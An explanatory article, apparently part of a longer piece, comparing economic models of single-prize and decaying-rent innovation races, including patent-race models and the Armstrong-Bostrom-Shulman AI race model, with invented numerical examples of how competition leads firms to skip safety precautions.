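# Races for One Prize and Races for Temporary Profits: What Each Predicts About Safety

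## How do a race for one prize and a race for temporary profits differ?

An innovation race is a research and development competition in which a firm's reward depends on reaching some point before its rivals. Economists model these races in two ways, which differ in what the leading firm wins.

Suppose two firms are working on the same battery chemistry. The first to find it gets a patent that bars the other from selling the battery, so the loser has spent its research budget for nothing. This is a *single-prize race*, in which the first to finish takes all or nearly all of a lasting reward. In a *decaying-rent race*, competition continues, and each lead earns an extra profit that shrinks as the rival catches up or overtakes. For example, one of two firms selling image-editing software releases a better version in March and takes most of the new customers. Its rival wins them back in July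 with an even better version, and neither firm expects to stay ahead for long. Both kinds of race give firms a reason to hurry, which may lead them to skip safety work, but how much they skip and when may differ between the two.

Patents are the usual example of the single prize, though real ones give less complete protection than the one in the battery example. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) write that second place may earn nothing if the discovery is patentable and nobody can "invent around" the patent, that is, reach the same end by a technical route it does not cover. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, concede that a patent does not generally stop imitation. They treat the contest as a race because payoffs jump depending on who finishes first. Losing does seem to hurt, since IPWatchdog's *How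 Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon their invention. It puts 10 to 11 percent of all patents in races (16 percent in computing). The prize need not be a patent. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note that the first firm to develop a product often takes a large share of the profits without one. They call the winner-takes-all assumption an idealisation, and they set aside contests in which everybody knows it is more profitable to come late, since firms would then wait for one another.

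Patents also appear in races for temporary profits. *Competition and Innovation* summarises a standard picture of innovation as a sequence of jumps, in which a new innovator leaps over the incumbent monopolist, patents the improvement, and becomes a temporary monopolist in turn. The two families of models differ in whether another round follows. The battery patent is valuable because nobody is about to make the battery obsolete, whereas in a sequence of jumps the incumbent loses its customers even though it still holds its patent. Other models of continuing competition have no jumps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms compete without a finish line and earn profits at every moment, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

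### Five terms

*Rent* is profit above what a firm would earn if rivals offered an equally good product. If a firm can charge $20 a month for the best program on the market but could charge only $12 once a rival matched it, $8 a month per subscriber is rent. Rent usually depends on the *gap*, which is how far the leader's technology is ahead of the follower's.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Economists in this field first applied the term to discoveries. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm spends money to raise its hazard rate of making the discovery. Recent work on AI also applies the term to disasters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes the probability of catastrophe about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent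 because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. If the hazard rates over a period sum to *H*, the probability that the event happens during that period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. If two firms each test their products for two weeks, and either would lose money by testing for longer or shorter while the other didn't change, their choices are an equilibrium, even if both would be happier with four weeks each. The heads of two AI companies described roughly this kind of preference in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that too,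 but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Many race models, including that of Fudenberg and colleagues, also exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats, such as a firm's vow to continue its research at a loss whatever its rival does.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others, such as smoke from a factory chimney. Anthropic described a larger one when it filed to sell shares to the public. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and most of the people exposed to those risks own no Anthropic shares. Gan uses the term *hazard externality* more narrowly, to mean that an AI company that speeds up adds to a danger all its competitors share but bears only part of what it adds. Including losses to people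 outside the industry, which Gan's calculation leaves out, would make the externality larger.

A race is *stationary* if it offers the same incentives at every date, so that firms' choices depend on the gap between them and not on the date. In a stationary software race, a firm two months ahead in 2026 faces the same decision as a firm two months ahead in 2030. This property does not neatly separate races for temporary profits from races for one prize. Grossman and Shapiro apply the word "stationary" to an early group of patent-race models in which firms compete for a single prize. The firms in these models stay level until one of them suddenly makes the discovery, and they cannot tell when the end is near.

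### The claim and its three parts

The claim under test is that a race for shrinking profits produces steady *corner-cutting*, while a race for one decisive prize produces a *final sprint*. Corner-cutting means doing less testing or safety work than the firm would do without competition. A final sprint is a rise in effort or risk-taking as the finish nears.

A week of extra testing costs the software firm about a week of rent. That will be just as true of the next release, so whatever the firm skips now it will presumably skip again. The battery firm may still make up a week lost early on, but if it loses a week when both firms are nearly done, it may lose the prize. The first argument assumes that the software firm's rent is about the same from one release to the next, which it will not be if the gap varies a lot. The second assumes that the battery firms know when they are nearly done.

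"Steady" and "sprint" also describe only the timing of risk. Someone worried about accidents wants to know more than that, so the claim splits into three questions.

1. When do firms take the risk: evenly, at particular gaps, or near an end?
2. How much risk do they take each time?
3. How much risk accumulates over the whole competition?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The figures below are invented and show the formula for hazard rates applied to four patterns of risk.

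| Pattern | Monthly hazard | Length | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, short | 1% throughout | 1 year | 11% |
| Sprint, short | none for 9 months, then 4% for 3 | 1 year | 11% |
| Steady, long | 1% throughout | 5 years | 45% |
| Sprint, long | none for 57 months, then 10% for 3 | 5 years | 26% |

Over one year, the steady firm and the sprinting firm are equally dangerous, although they take their risks at completely different times. Over five years, the sprinting firm is the safer of the two, even though it has by far the worst single month. If the last row were 30 percent a month instead, the order would reverse (the probability would become 59 percent). So even if the claim about timing is right, it is not enough to determine which race people should prefer to live through.

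The pace of releases also matters. A firm that drops one week of testing from every release drops four weeks a year if it releases quarterly and twelve if it releases monthly, though its behaviour per release is the same. Evidence about how long firms test also doesn't show how much, if at all, skipping a week raises the hazard rate, because the skipped tests might have caught a fault or might have been useless.

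### Effort, gambles and corner-cutting

People say that a competitor "takes more risk" or "pushes harder" when they mean any of three different things.

*Research effort* is the money, staff and equipment that a firm puts into finishing sooner. A firm that has its engineers work through the weekend, for example, is putting in more effort. Most patent-race models describe this kind of spending. In Grossman and Shapiro's version, a firm picks its speed, and each further increase in speed costs more than the last because promising ideas and talented researchers are in short supply. Earlier models were simpler and tied the speed of research to what Fudenberg and Koh call "a single investment choice". If the project fails, the firm has wasted its own money.

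A *technical gamble* is the choice of a risky method, which may fail, over a safer one. For example, one method might be certain to deliver in twelve months, while another with the same budget has even odds of delivering in six or eighteen. Both take twelve months on average, but only the second can beat a rival due to finish in ten, so it is the only sensible choice for a firm that must win. Dasgupta and Maskin study speed and riskiness separately. To study speed, they let a firm choose a project that makes better outcomes more likely across the board. To study riskiness, they hold the average outcome fixed and let the firm choose how widely the outcomes spread.

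A smaller literature treats the choice of gamble as the firm's main decision. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) let competitors for a winner-takes-all patent choose how risky their research is, or how closely its results are correlated with their rivals'. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) notes that the earlier race models he reviews all define strategy as some measure of effort. He instead fixes the budget and has each firm choose between two research paths. His example is two laboratories choosing which ceramic to try in a superconductor. If they choose the same one, both succeed or both fail. In *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (2003), Cabral has firms choose between a technology that advances predictably and one that advances in irregular jumps. In all of these models, a firm whose gamble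 fails falls behind, but nobody else is harmed.

Corner-cutting is different because it can harm others. The firm saves time and keeps the profit, while its customers or the public bear much of the damage if the product is dangerous. AI researchers have modelled this directly since at least 2013, when *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) described teams that can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. The classic patent-race models leave this out. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their own work from those models on the grounds that research in the older models does not generate a disaster hazard that all the firms share.

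A result about effort therefore does not carry over to safety without further argument. In a patent-race model, for example, both firms may spend more as they near the finish. But a firm can make this final sprint by hiring fifty engineers, which leaves the public no worse off.

Effort might increase danger in at least two ways. First, research and safety draw on the same resources. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger systems, and safety research, so extra computing power for one use has to come from another. Second, speed may be dangerous in itself. Gan includes a *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. In the main version of Gan's model, safety research keeps a fixed share of computing power, so a company can endanger everyone by going faster without reducing that share.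 The remedy would then be *pacing*, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. A rule that only required more testing might not fix the problem.

### Why the kind of race matters for AI

Writers on AI competition often treat the two races as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of pressure on safety "when speed provides decisive advantages", which fits a race for one prize. It also describes companies answering a rival's announcement with quick releases of their own and cutting planned safety evaluations short, which could happen every few months even if no release gave a decisive advantage.

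AI companies have grounds for expecting either race. The case for expecting temporary profits is that leads look short. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front in June 2026 but said the lead "could be fleeting". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said that month that many other companies might have models in the class of its Mythos system within six to twelve months. PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) gives leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, a half-life of six to twelve months. It adds that customers' costs of switching supplier do not fade at the same rate, so rent may outlast the technical lead that created it.

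In a race for one prize, a single system could settle the contest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share filing as a plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals without it. That is not a claim that one company will win for good. But if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue, and the fear that a rival might do so could be enough to push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

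A company's choices depend on which race it thinks it is in, whether or not it is right. If it expects rivals to match its next model by the summer, it will weigh a month of extra testing against a month or so of temporary profits. If its directors believe that the next model will decide the contest, they will weigh the same month against everything the company might ever earn.

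## When do competitors for a single prize speed up?

A firm can speed up near the end of a race only if it can tell that the end is near, and in the early, stationary patent races it cannot. In Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), both titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm's spending sets its hazard rate of discovery, and chance determines when the discovery comes. Research of this kind is like rolling a die until a six comes up. Spending more buys more rolls a day, but a hundred failed rolls do not make the next one any likelier to succeed. Economists call such races *memoryless*. Since a firm's prospects are the same every day, it has no reason to change its effort until somebody makes the discovery.

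The two models differ in when the firm pays. In Loury's race it commits its whole research budget at the start, while in Lee and Wilde's it pays a running cost that stops once any firm wins. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains how this difference determines whether firms invest more or less when another competitor joins. The newcomer lowers every firm's chance of winning. If firms commit the money in advance, each gets less for the same outlay and invests less. If they pay as they go, the newcomer also shortens the race, which cuts each firm's expected costs, and each invests more. Reinganum finds running costs more reasonable because a firm can and would stop work when a rival wins.

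A numerical example shows how much pressure a memoryless race can produce. Suppose that the prize is worth 10, that a firm pays *p*² a year for a hazard rate of *p* a year, and that firms discount future money at 10 percent a year. Under Lee and Wilde's assumptions, a firm with no rival chooses a hazard rate of 0.91. Two competing firms choose 3.37 each, and three choose 4.01 each. With two firms, each one's hazard rate is nearly four times the lone firm's, and it stays constant throughout the race. If the extra speed came from skipping tests, this race for one prize would produce steady corner-cutting, which is the pattern that, according to the claim under test, comes from shrinking profits.

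A closing date changes this. Reinganum's firms can vary their effort over time, and they abandon the project if nobody has succeeded by a known date. They work harder as the date approaches. Part of the rise is an artefact because, as Vickers (1985) points out in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, these firms discount their research costs but not the prize, which makes work look cheaper the longer they put it off. If they discount both and the closing date is distant, the race reduces to a special case of Lee and Wilde's. But some of the rise remains even if the discount rate in Reinganum's formula is zero. With two firms, each then works at two-thirds of its last-day rate while the date is far off. Success is worth more on the last day because a firm that fails then has nothing left, whereas a firm that fails with years to go still has a position worth a third of the prize. A known deadline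 can therefore make firms speed up even when nobody makes visible progress.

Firms may also doubt that the discovery is possible. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) find in *Racing with a rearview mirror* that investment then stays constant until the firms' shared belief in the project falls to a threshold, when it stops for good. If results arrive with a long enough delay, firms instead alternate between periods of declining investment and periods of none.

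### A race with two stages

Grossman and Shapiro add an intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race. To win, a firm must complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development, and each firm knows immediately when its rival completes the first. Success within a stage is still a matter of luck, but a firm can now be ahead of, behind or level with its rival, and it knows when it has only one stage left.

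*V* is the value of a firm's position, and *p* is the firm's effort, measured as its hazard rate of completing its current stage. The first subscript is the number of stages the firm has completed and the second is the number its rival has completed, so *V*₁₀ is the value of leading. *W* is the prize, *r* is the discount rate and *c*(*p*) is the running cost of effort. Each position has a value equation.

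- Both in the last stage: *rV*₁₁ = −*c*(*p*₁₁) + *p*₁₁(*W* − *V*₁₁) + *p*₁₁(0 − *V*₁₁)
- Leader: *rV*₁₀ = −*c*(*p*₁₀) + *p*₁₀(*W* − *V*₁₀) + *p*₀₁(*V*₁₁ − *V*₁₀)
- Follower: *rV*₀₁ = −*c*(*p*₀₁) + *p*₀₁(*V*₁₁ − *V*₀₁) + *p*₁₀(0 − *V*₀₁)
- Both in the first stage: *rV*₀₀ = −*c*(*p*₀₀) + *p*₀₀(*V*₁₀ − *V*₀₀) + *p*₀₀(*V*₀₁ − *V*₀₀)

Each equation treats the firm's position as an asset. The asset's return, on the left, equals what the firm pays out, plus the chance of its own success times the value success would add, plus the chance of the rival's success times the resulting change in value, which is a loss. For example, a leader whose rival catches up drops from *V*₁₀ to *V*₁₁ rather than losing everything.

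A firm raises its effort until the marginal cost of speed, *c*′(*p*), equals the value its own success would add. This gives *c*′(*p*₁₁) = *W* − *V*₁₁ for a firm tied in the last stage, *c*′(*p*₁₀) = *W* − *V*₁₀ for a leader, *c*′(*p*₀₁) = *V*₁₁ − *V*₀₁ for a follower, and *c*′(*p*₀₀) = *V*₁₀ − *V*₀₀ at the start. One solves the last stage first and works backwards, because the value of each earlier position depends on the later ones.

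With the same numbers as before (a prize of 10, a cost of *p*², a discount rate of 0.1 and no fixed cost of staying in the race), marginal cost is 2*p*, so effort is half the value that success adds.

| Position | Value | What success adds | Effort | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in first stage (each) | 2.41 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 3.2 |
| Leader | 5.99 | 4.01 | 2.01 | 4.0 |
| Follower | 0.75 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
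| Both in last stage (each) | 3.27 | 6.73 | 3.37 | 11.3 |

Effort peaks when both firms are in the last stage. A leader's position is already worth 5.99, so winning the prize adds only 4.01. When its rival catches up, the value of that position falls to 3.27 and winning adds 6.73. The firm that has just caught up also has more to gain, because its next success brings the whole prize instead of a tie. Each firm's effort also lowers the value of the other's position, which increases what the other gains by winning and makes it work even harder. Grossman and Shapiro prove that a firm tied in the last stage always works harder than a leader, a follower or a firm at the start, as long as each increase in speed costs more than the one before.

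Getting closer to the prize increases effort much less on its own. A firm with no rival would raise its effort only from 0.81 in the first stage to 0.91 in the second, because it discounts a nearer prize less. Most of the jump in effort to 3.37 comes from having a rival equally close to the finish.

With these numbers, once one firm leads, the follower has about a 39 percent chance, or 1.26/(1.26 + 2.01), of catching up before the leader finishes. In the other 61 percent of races, the leader wins without a tie in the last stage, and the firms' combined effort falls slightly, from about 3.6 at the start to 3.3. When a tie does happen, it brings a very intense burst of effort that lasts less than two months on average.

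Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race over a wide range of prizes, discount rates and costs. Usually the firm that took the lead sped up and its rival slowed down. If speed became more expensive only gradually, the new leader sometimes slowed down too, because it faced a weaker challenge. Followers dropped out when fixed costs were high or the prize was small. No follower in the simulations sped up after falling behind, but Grossman and Shapiro also constructed an example in which one does. In that example, firms can choose only a slow or a fast pace, and both start slowly and switch to the fast pace as soon as either completes the first stage.

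A tie in the last stage sets off the burst, and arrangements such as licensing can create one. If the leader licenses its intermediate result to the follower, the follower does not have to repeat the work, but both firms are then in the last stage. In the worked case, their combined positions are worth 6.54 after such a deal and 6.74 without one, so they would be better off not sharing.

A patent on the intermediate result has the opposite effect. It removes the loser from the race, so the winner completes the second stage alone, at an effort of 0.91. Because the patent now decides the race, each firm's effort in the first stage rises from 1.79 to 2.76.

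### When a head start ends the race

A race needs at least two active firms, and a small lead can be enough to make one of them drop out. In the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and the firm cannot speed up its research. The prize would cover one firm's costs, but not those of two firms that both stay to the end. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

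If both firms stayed in, both would gain experience, and the early starter would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. It would never quit after that, so the late starter, still facing a loss, would have to. Since both firms can foresee this, the late starter leaves at once to save its money. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result *ε-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

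A late starter could get lucky and make the discovery first, but that chance alone does not keep it in the race. It must also have some hope of becoming the favourite, which *leapfrogging* can provide. If the research has two stages, a less experienced firm may finish the first stage before its rival, jump ahead, and perhaps drive the rival out. Jumping ahead can become less valuable over time, however, because a rival with enough experience will stay in the race even after losing the first stage.

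In another version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late, which also allows leapfrogging. A firm can take one step in a period at low cost, or two steps at more than double the cost. Firms that are level both hurry if the finish is not too far away. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader continues slowly. When the gap is one step, neither firm benefits from being predictable. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would hurry and catch up. If the leader always hurried, the follower would quit and the extra spending would be wasted. So the leader hurries some of the time, and the follower sometimes hurries and sometimes quits.

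Suppose that the prize is 10, a slow period costs 0.5 and a fast one costs 1.5. A firm that is one step ahead speeds up 25 percent of the time with four or five steps to go, 57 percent with two or three, and 70 percent with one. Near the finish, a follower that draws level has fewer expensive periods left, so chasing is more attractive and the leader must speed up more often to discourage it. Even so, the follower gives up 80 to 92 percent of the time at these distances.

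As the delay before firms learn of their rivals' progress shrinks to zero, any lead again becomes decisive. Better information about rivals can therefore make a race less intense in this model, but it does so by leaving only one firm in it. In longer races between firms that start level, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the burst of research can come before the end, and that a single firm eventually emerges after it.

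### Narrow gaps and accumulated knowledge

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for races without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as it would have without a rival, and any effect the rival has is limited to the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. A firm that has further to go can therefore still deter its rival from competing.

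Races for a single prize stay competitive for longer when luck affects progress. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. Laboratory subjects in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* also worked hardest when tied, less hard when leading, and least when following.

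Whether a narrow gap leads to a final sprint depends on how the race is won. In one of Vickers's models, the prize goes to the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages, and the firms compete hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. In his other model, which resembles a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead. The firms can't approach this finish together, because it is near only when one of them has a large lead. Effort falls markedly once either firm takes a lead, so they work hardest when they are level and the finish is far away, and ease off as it approaches.

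Even that may not be enough if past research can still lead to a discovery. In the staged races, a firm's earlier work within its current stage doesn't affect its chance of success. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops this assumption. He gives the example of a laboratory that grows cultures of bacteria. The cultures it started last month may produce the discovery next month, even if it starts no new ones. A firm with plenty of experiments under way can therefore spend less on new ones.

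Doraszelski solved five versions of this race numerically. In one, past work has no value and a firm's spending is constant. In three, a firm spends less as its own knowledge grows, and the follower outspends the leader. Total spending in these three is highest when the firms' knowledge is unequal, so competition is not always most intense between equals. The fifth is the only version in which a firm speeds up as its own knowledge grows. Each addition to knowledge in that version is worth more than the one before, and the firm's spending rises at first and then falls.

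Doraszelski argues that real followers often do fight back. When the chip designer Transmeta unveiled a very low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it the next year and overtake it soon afterwards. This is only one case, and Intel was hardly competing for a single discovery, so it does not show which model is better. But it is evidence against assuming that a firm will ease off when it falls behind. The staged race seems the better model for a company whose past work is valuable only once it completes the next step. Doraszelski's race probably fits better if past work keeps generating chances of success, and a final sprint is then much less certain.

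### Gambling to catch up

A follower can also change its method instead of its effort. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models this with two firms that pay the same running cost. Each can take a safe route, which advances at a constant speed, or a risky one, which may carry it far forward or set it back. The leader's chance of winning the whole prize is the same at every moment, and the follower cannot win unless it takes the lead. Either firm can quit permanently.

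The follower always takes the risky route until it quits, however poor that route is on average. If both firms took the safe route, the gap would never close, and the follower would be spending money on a race it was sure to lose. It quits once the gap is so wide that even success on the risky route wouldn't justify the cost.

The leader never takes the risky route if it is no faster on average than the safe one, and always takes it if it is much faster. If it is only moderately faster, the leader takes the safe route while the gap is narrow and the risky one when the follower is close to quitting. A little more progress would then make the follower quit and secure the prize, and the lead is large enough to absorb a setback.

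The boundary between "in between" and "much faster" can be stated exactly. Let π be the risky route's average speed advantage, σ the size of its random swings and λ the leader's hazard rate of winning. The leader always gambles if π/σ is at least ½√(*r* + λ) × *f*, where *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the prize grows relative to running costs. A bigger prize raises this threshold, making the leader more cautious because it has more to lose.

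Suppose, for example, that the leader would win after about thirteen months on average (λ = 0.9 a year), the discount rate is 0.1, and the leader's expected winnings per year are twice its running cost. After a year on the risky route, a firm is typically about a year's worth of safe progress ahead of or behind the average. The follower and the leader then behave as follows.

| Average speed of the risky route | Follower | Leader |
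|---|---|---|
| Half that of the safe route | Gambles until 6.7 months behind, then quits | Never gambles |
| Same as the safe route | Gambles until 7.1 months behind, then quits | Never gambles |
| 20% faster | Gambles until it quits | Gambles when the follower is within 5 months of quitting |
| At least 34% faster | Gambles until 10 months behind, then quits | Always gambles |

In the first two rows, halving the average speed of the risky route barely changes how long the follower persists with it. The follower wants the variation in speed and will accept a very low average to get it.

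In Liu's contest, these gambles depend on the gap between the firms, not on the date. The leader may win at any moment, so there is no final stretch, and a firm that falls behind in the first week gambles just as it would a year later. A larger prize relative to running costs lets a follower fall further behind before it quits, so followers gamble over a wider range of gaps.

### What the models leave out

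None of these models includes harm to outsiders. When economists call the effort in such races excessive, they mean that rivals spend more than would maximise their joint profits, partly because they duplicate each other's work.

The models do not separate speed gained by hiring engineers from speed gained by cancelling safety tests, so the rise in effort from 1.79 to 3.37 could leave the public as safe as before or put it in much greater danger.

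## How much safety is given up to win a single prize?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot hire engineers or buy computers, so a team that wants to finish sooner has to skip precautions.

The model has *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, *c*, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of *safety*, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. A team with capability 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4. The winning team's AI then has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

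Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, which corresponds to a pure race for one prize, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its safety, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, most gaps in skill are too large for the weaker team to close by skipping precautions.

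### Three states of knowledge

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things matter.

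- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that it was trailing its best rival by less than ε.
- Each extra win is worth *se*, because its own success has an expected value of *s* and a rival's has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*).
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so (ε/μ) × *se* = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams take complete precautions.

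In the second case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions.

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

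Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster when μ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/((*n* + 1)*e*) |

These formulas hold until μ is large enough for some winners to take complete precautions. Beyond that point, the first probability is zero and the second is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*). The third gains the term (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/((*n* + 1)*e*μ^*n*). The results for two teams at full enmity are as follows.

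| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 9.7% |

### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

With μ = 1, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety of 0.5. A team that knows its own capability, *x*, chooses *x*/2, which is less than 0.5 unless the team has the highest possible capability.

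A weak team takes more risk once it knows that it is weak, because it rarely wins and so seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. A strong team still doesn't relax, because the weak teams' corner-cutting brings the scores closer together. Capabilities range from 0 to 1, but scores range only from 0 to 0.5, so giving up a little safety raises a strong team's chance of winning by twice as much as it would if scores were as spread out as capabilities.

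If capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With two teams and μ = 2, three quarters of races have a lead of less than 1, and in all of these the winner skips some precautions. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, can't tell whether its race is close, so it decides based on the average over all races. On that average, complete safety is the better choice.

As μ grows, private knowledge becomes much safer than public knowledge. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low, which means every team's capability is low. With public knowledge, it takes risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability. But the order can reverse when enmity is lower. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public. Public knowledge can also be safer if a higher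 score only improves a team's odds of winning instead of guaranteeing victory.

Adding teams also generally raises the risk. At full enmity with μ = 2, five teams that know nothing about capabilities run a 60 percent risk, whereas two such teams run none. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from extra danger, but cutting safety by ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. More teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

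*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about additional competitors. It studies players whose activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Both models imply that having a rival is dangerous, but risk does not necessarily rise with each additional competitor.

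### Does the model imply a final sprint?

Each team in Armstrong's model chooses its safety level once, so the model predicts how much safety the winner gives up but not when during the race. Fudenberg and Koh call it static for this reason. Armstrong and colleagues do describe a ratchet in their conclusion. If the race takes some time, each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. This decline would be gradual and need not be related to the end of the race.

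The model produces a sprint only when combined with a staged race such as Grossman and Shapiro's, in which effort peaks when both firms reach the last stage. Corner-cutting may not peak there, because a firm in their race spends money to go faster, whereas a firm that skips precautions loses something only if a disaster happens. It then loses whatever its position in the race was worth. A firm close to the prize has more to lose, so it might be more careful.

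A calculation with invented numbers shows which effect is stronger. Two firms run a two-stage race like Grossman and Shapiro's. A firm that skips a share *k* of its precautions completes its current stage at a rate of 1 + 5*k* a year. When it completes the stage, there is a probability *k* of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Speed costs no money, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

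If *V* is the value of a firm's position now and *V*′ is its value after completing the stage safely, the firm chooses *k* to maximise (1 + 5*k*)((1 − *k*)*V*′ − *V*). The solution is *k* = 0.4 − *V*/(2*V*′), or zero if that is negative. It depends only on the ratio *V*/*V*′, so the size of the prize cancels out.

| Position | Value, as a share of the prize | *V*/*V*′ | Risk of disaster on completing the stage |
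|---|---|---|---|
| Both in first stage (each) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Leader | 0.56 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Follower | 0.17 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Both in last stage (each) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 21% |

A firm without a rival would give up no safety. With a rival, firms still take the most risk when they are tied in the last stage, so the inference from effort to safety holds there. It fails for the follower, which made the least effort of any firm in Grossman and Shapiro's worked case but here takes nearly as much risk as a firm in the final tie, because its position is worth so little that it has little to lose.

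The sprint also accounts for a fairly small part of the total danger. The probability of a disaster during this race is 34 percent. Only 8 points of that come from the final tie, which fewer than four in ten races reach, while 12 come from the first stage. If skipping precautions added twice as much speed, the four risks in the table would be about 20, 20, 25 and 27 percent. The race would be more dangerous throughout, but the final rise would be proportionally smaller.

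These results assume that there is as much safety work to skip in the first stage as in the last, and that skipping it is just as dangerous. AI development may not be like that. In Gan's model, companies divide their computing power the same way throughout the race, yet three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when the systems are most capable and progress is fastest. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard averages about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 percent a month for the last three. Gan assumes the three-quarters figure, so it is not evidence that real danger will arrive late. But the model does mean that a peak in danger near the finish would not show that companies had started to cut more corners.

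### When laggards take more risk than leaders

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine laggards in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and has some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait or deploy the technology at once. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, at the second level, a weaker version it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, so all the danger comes from states that deploy before reaching that level.

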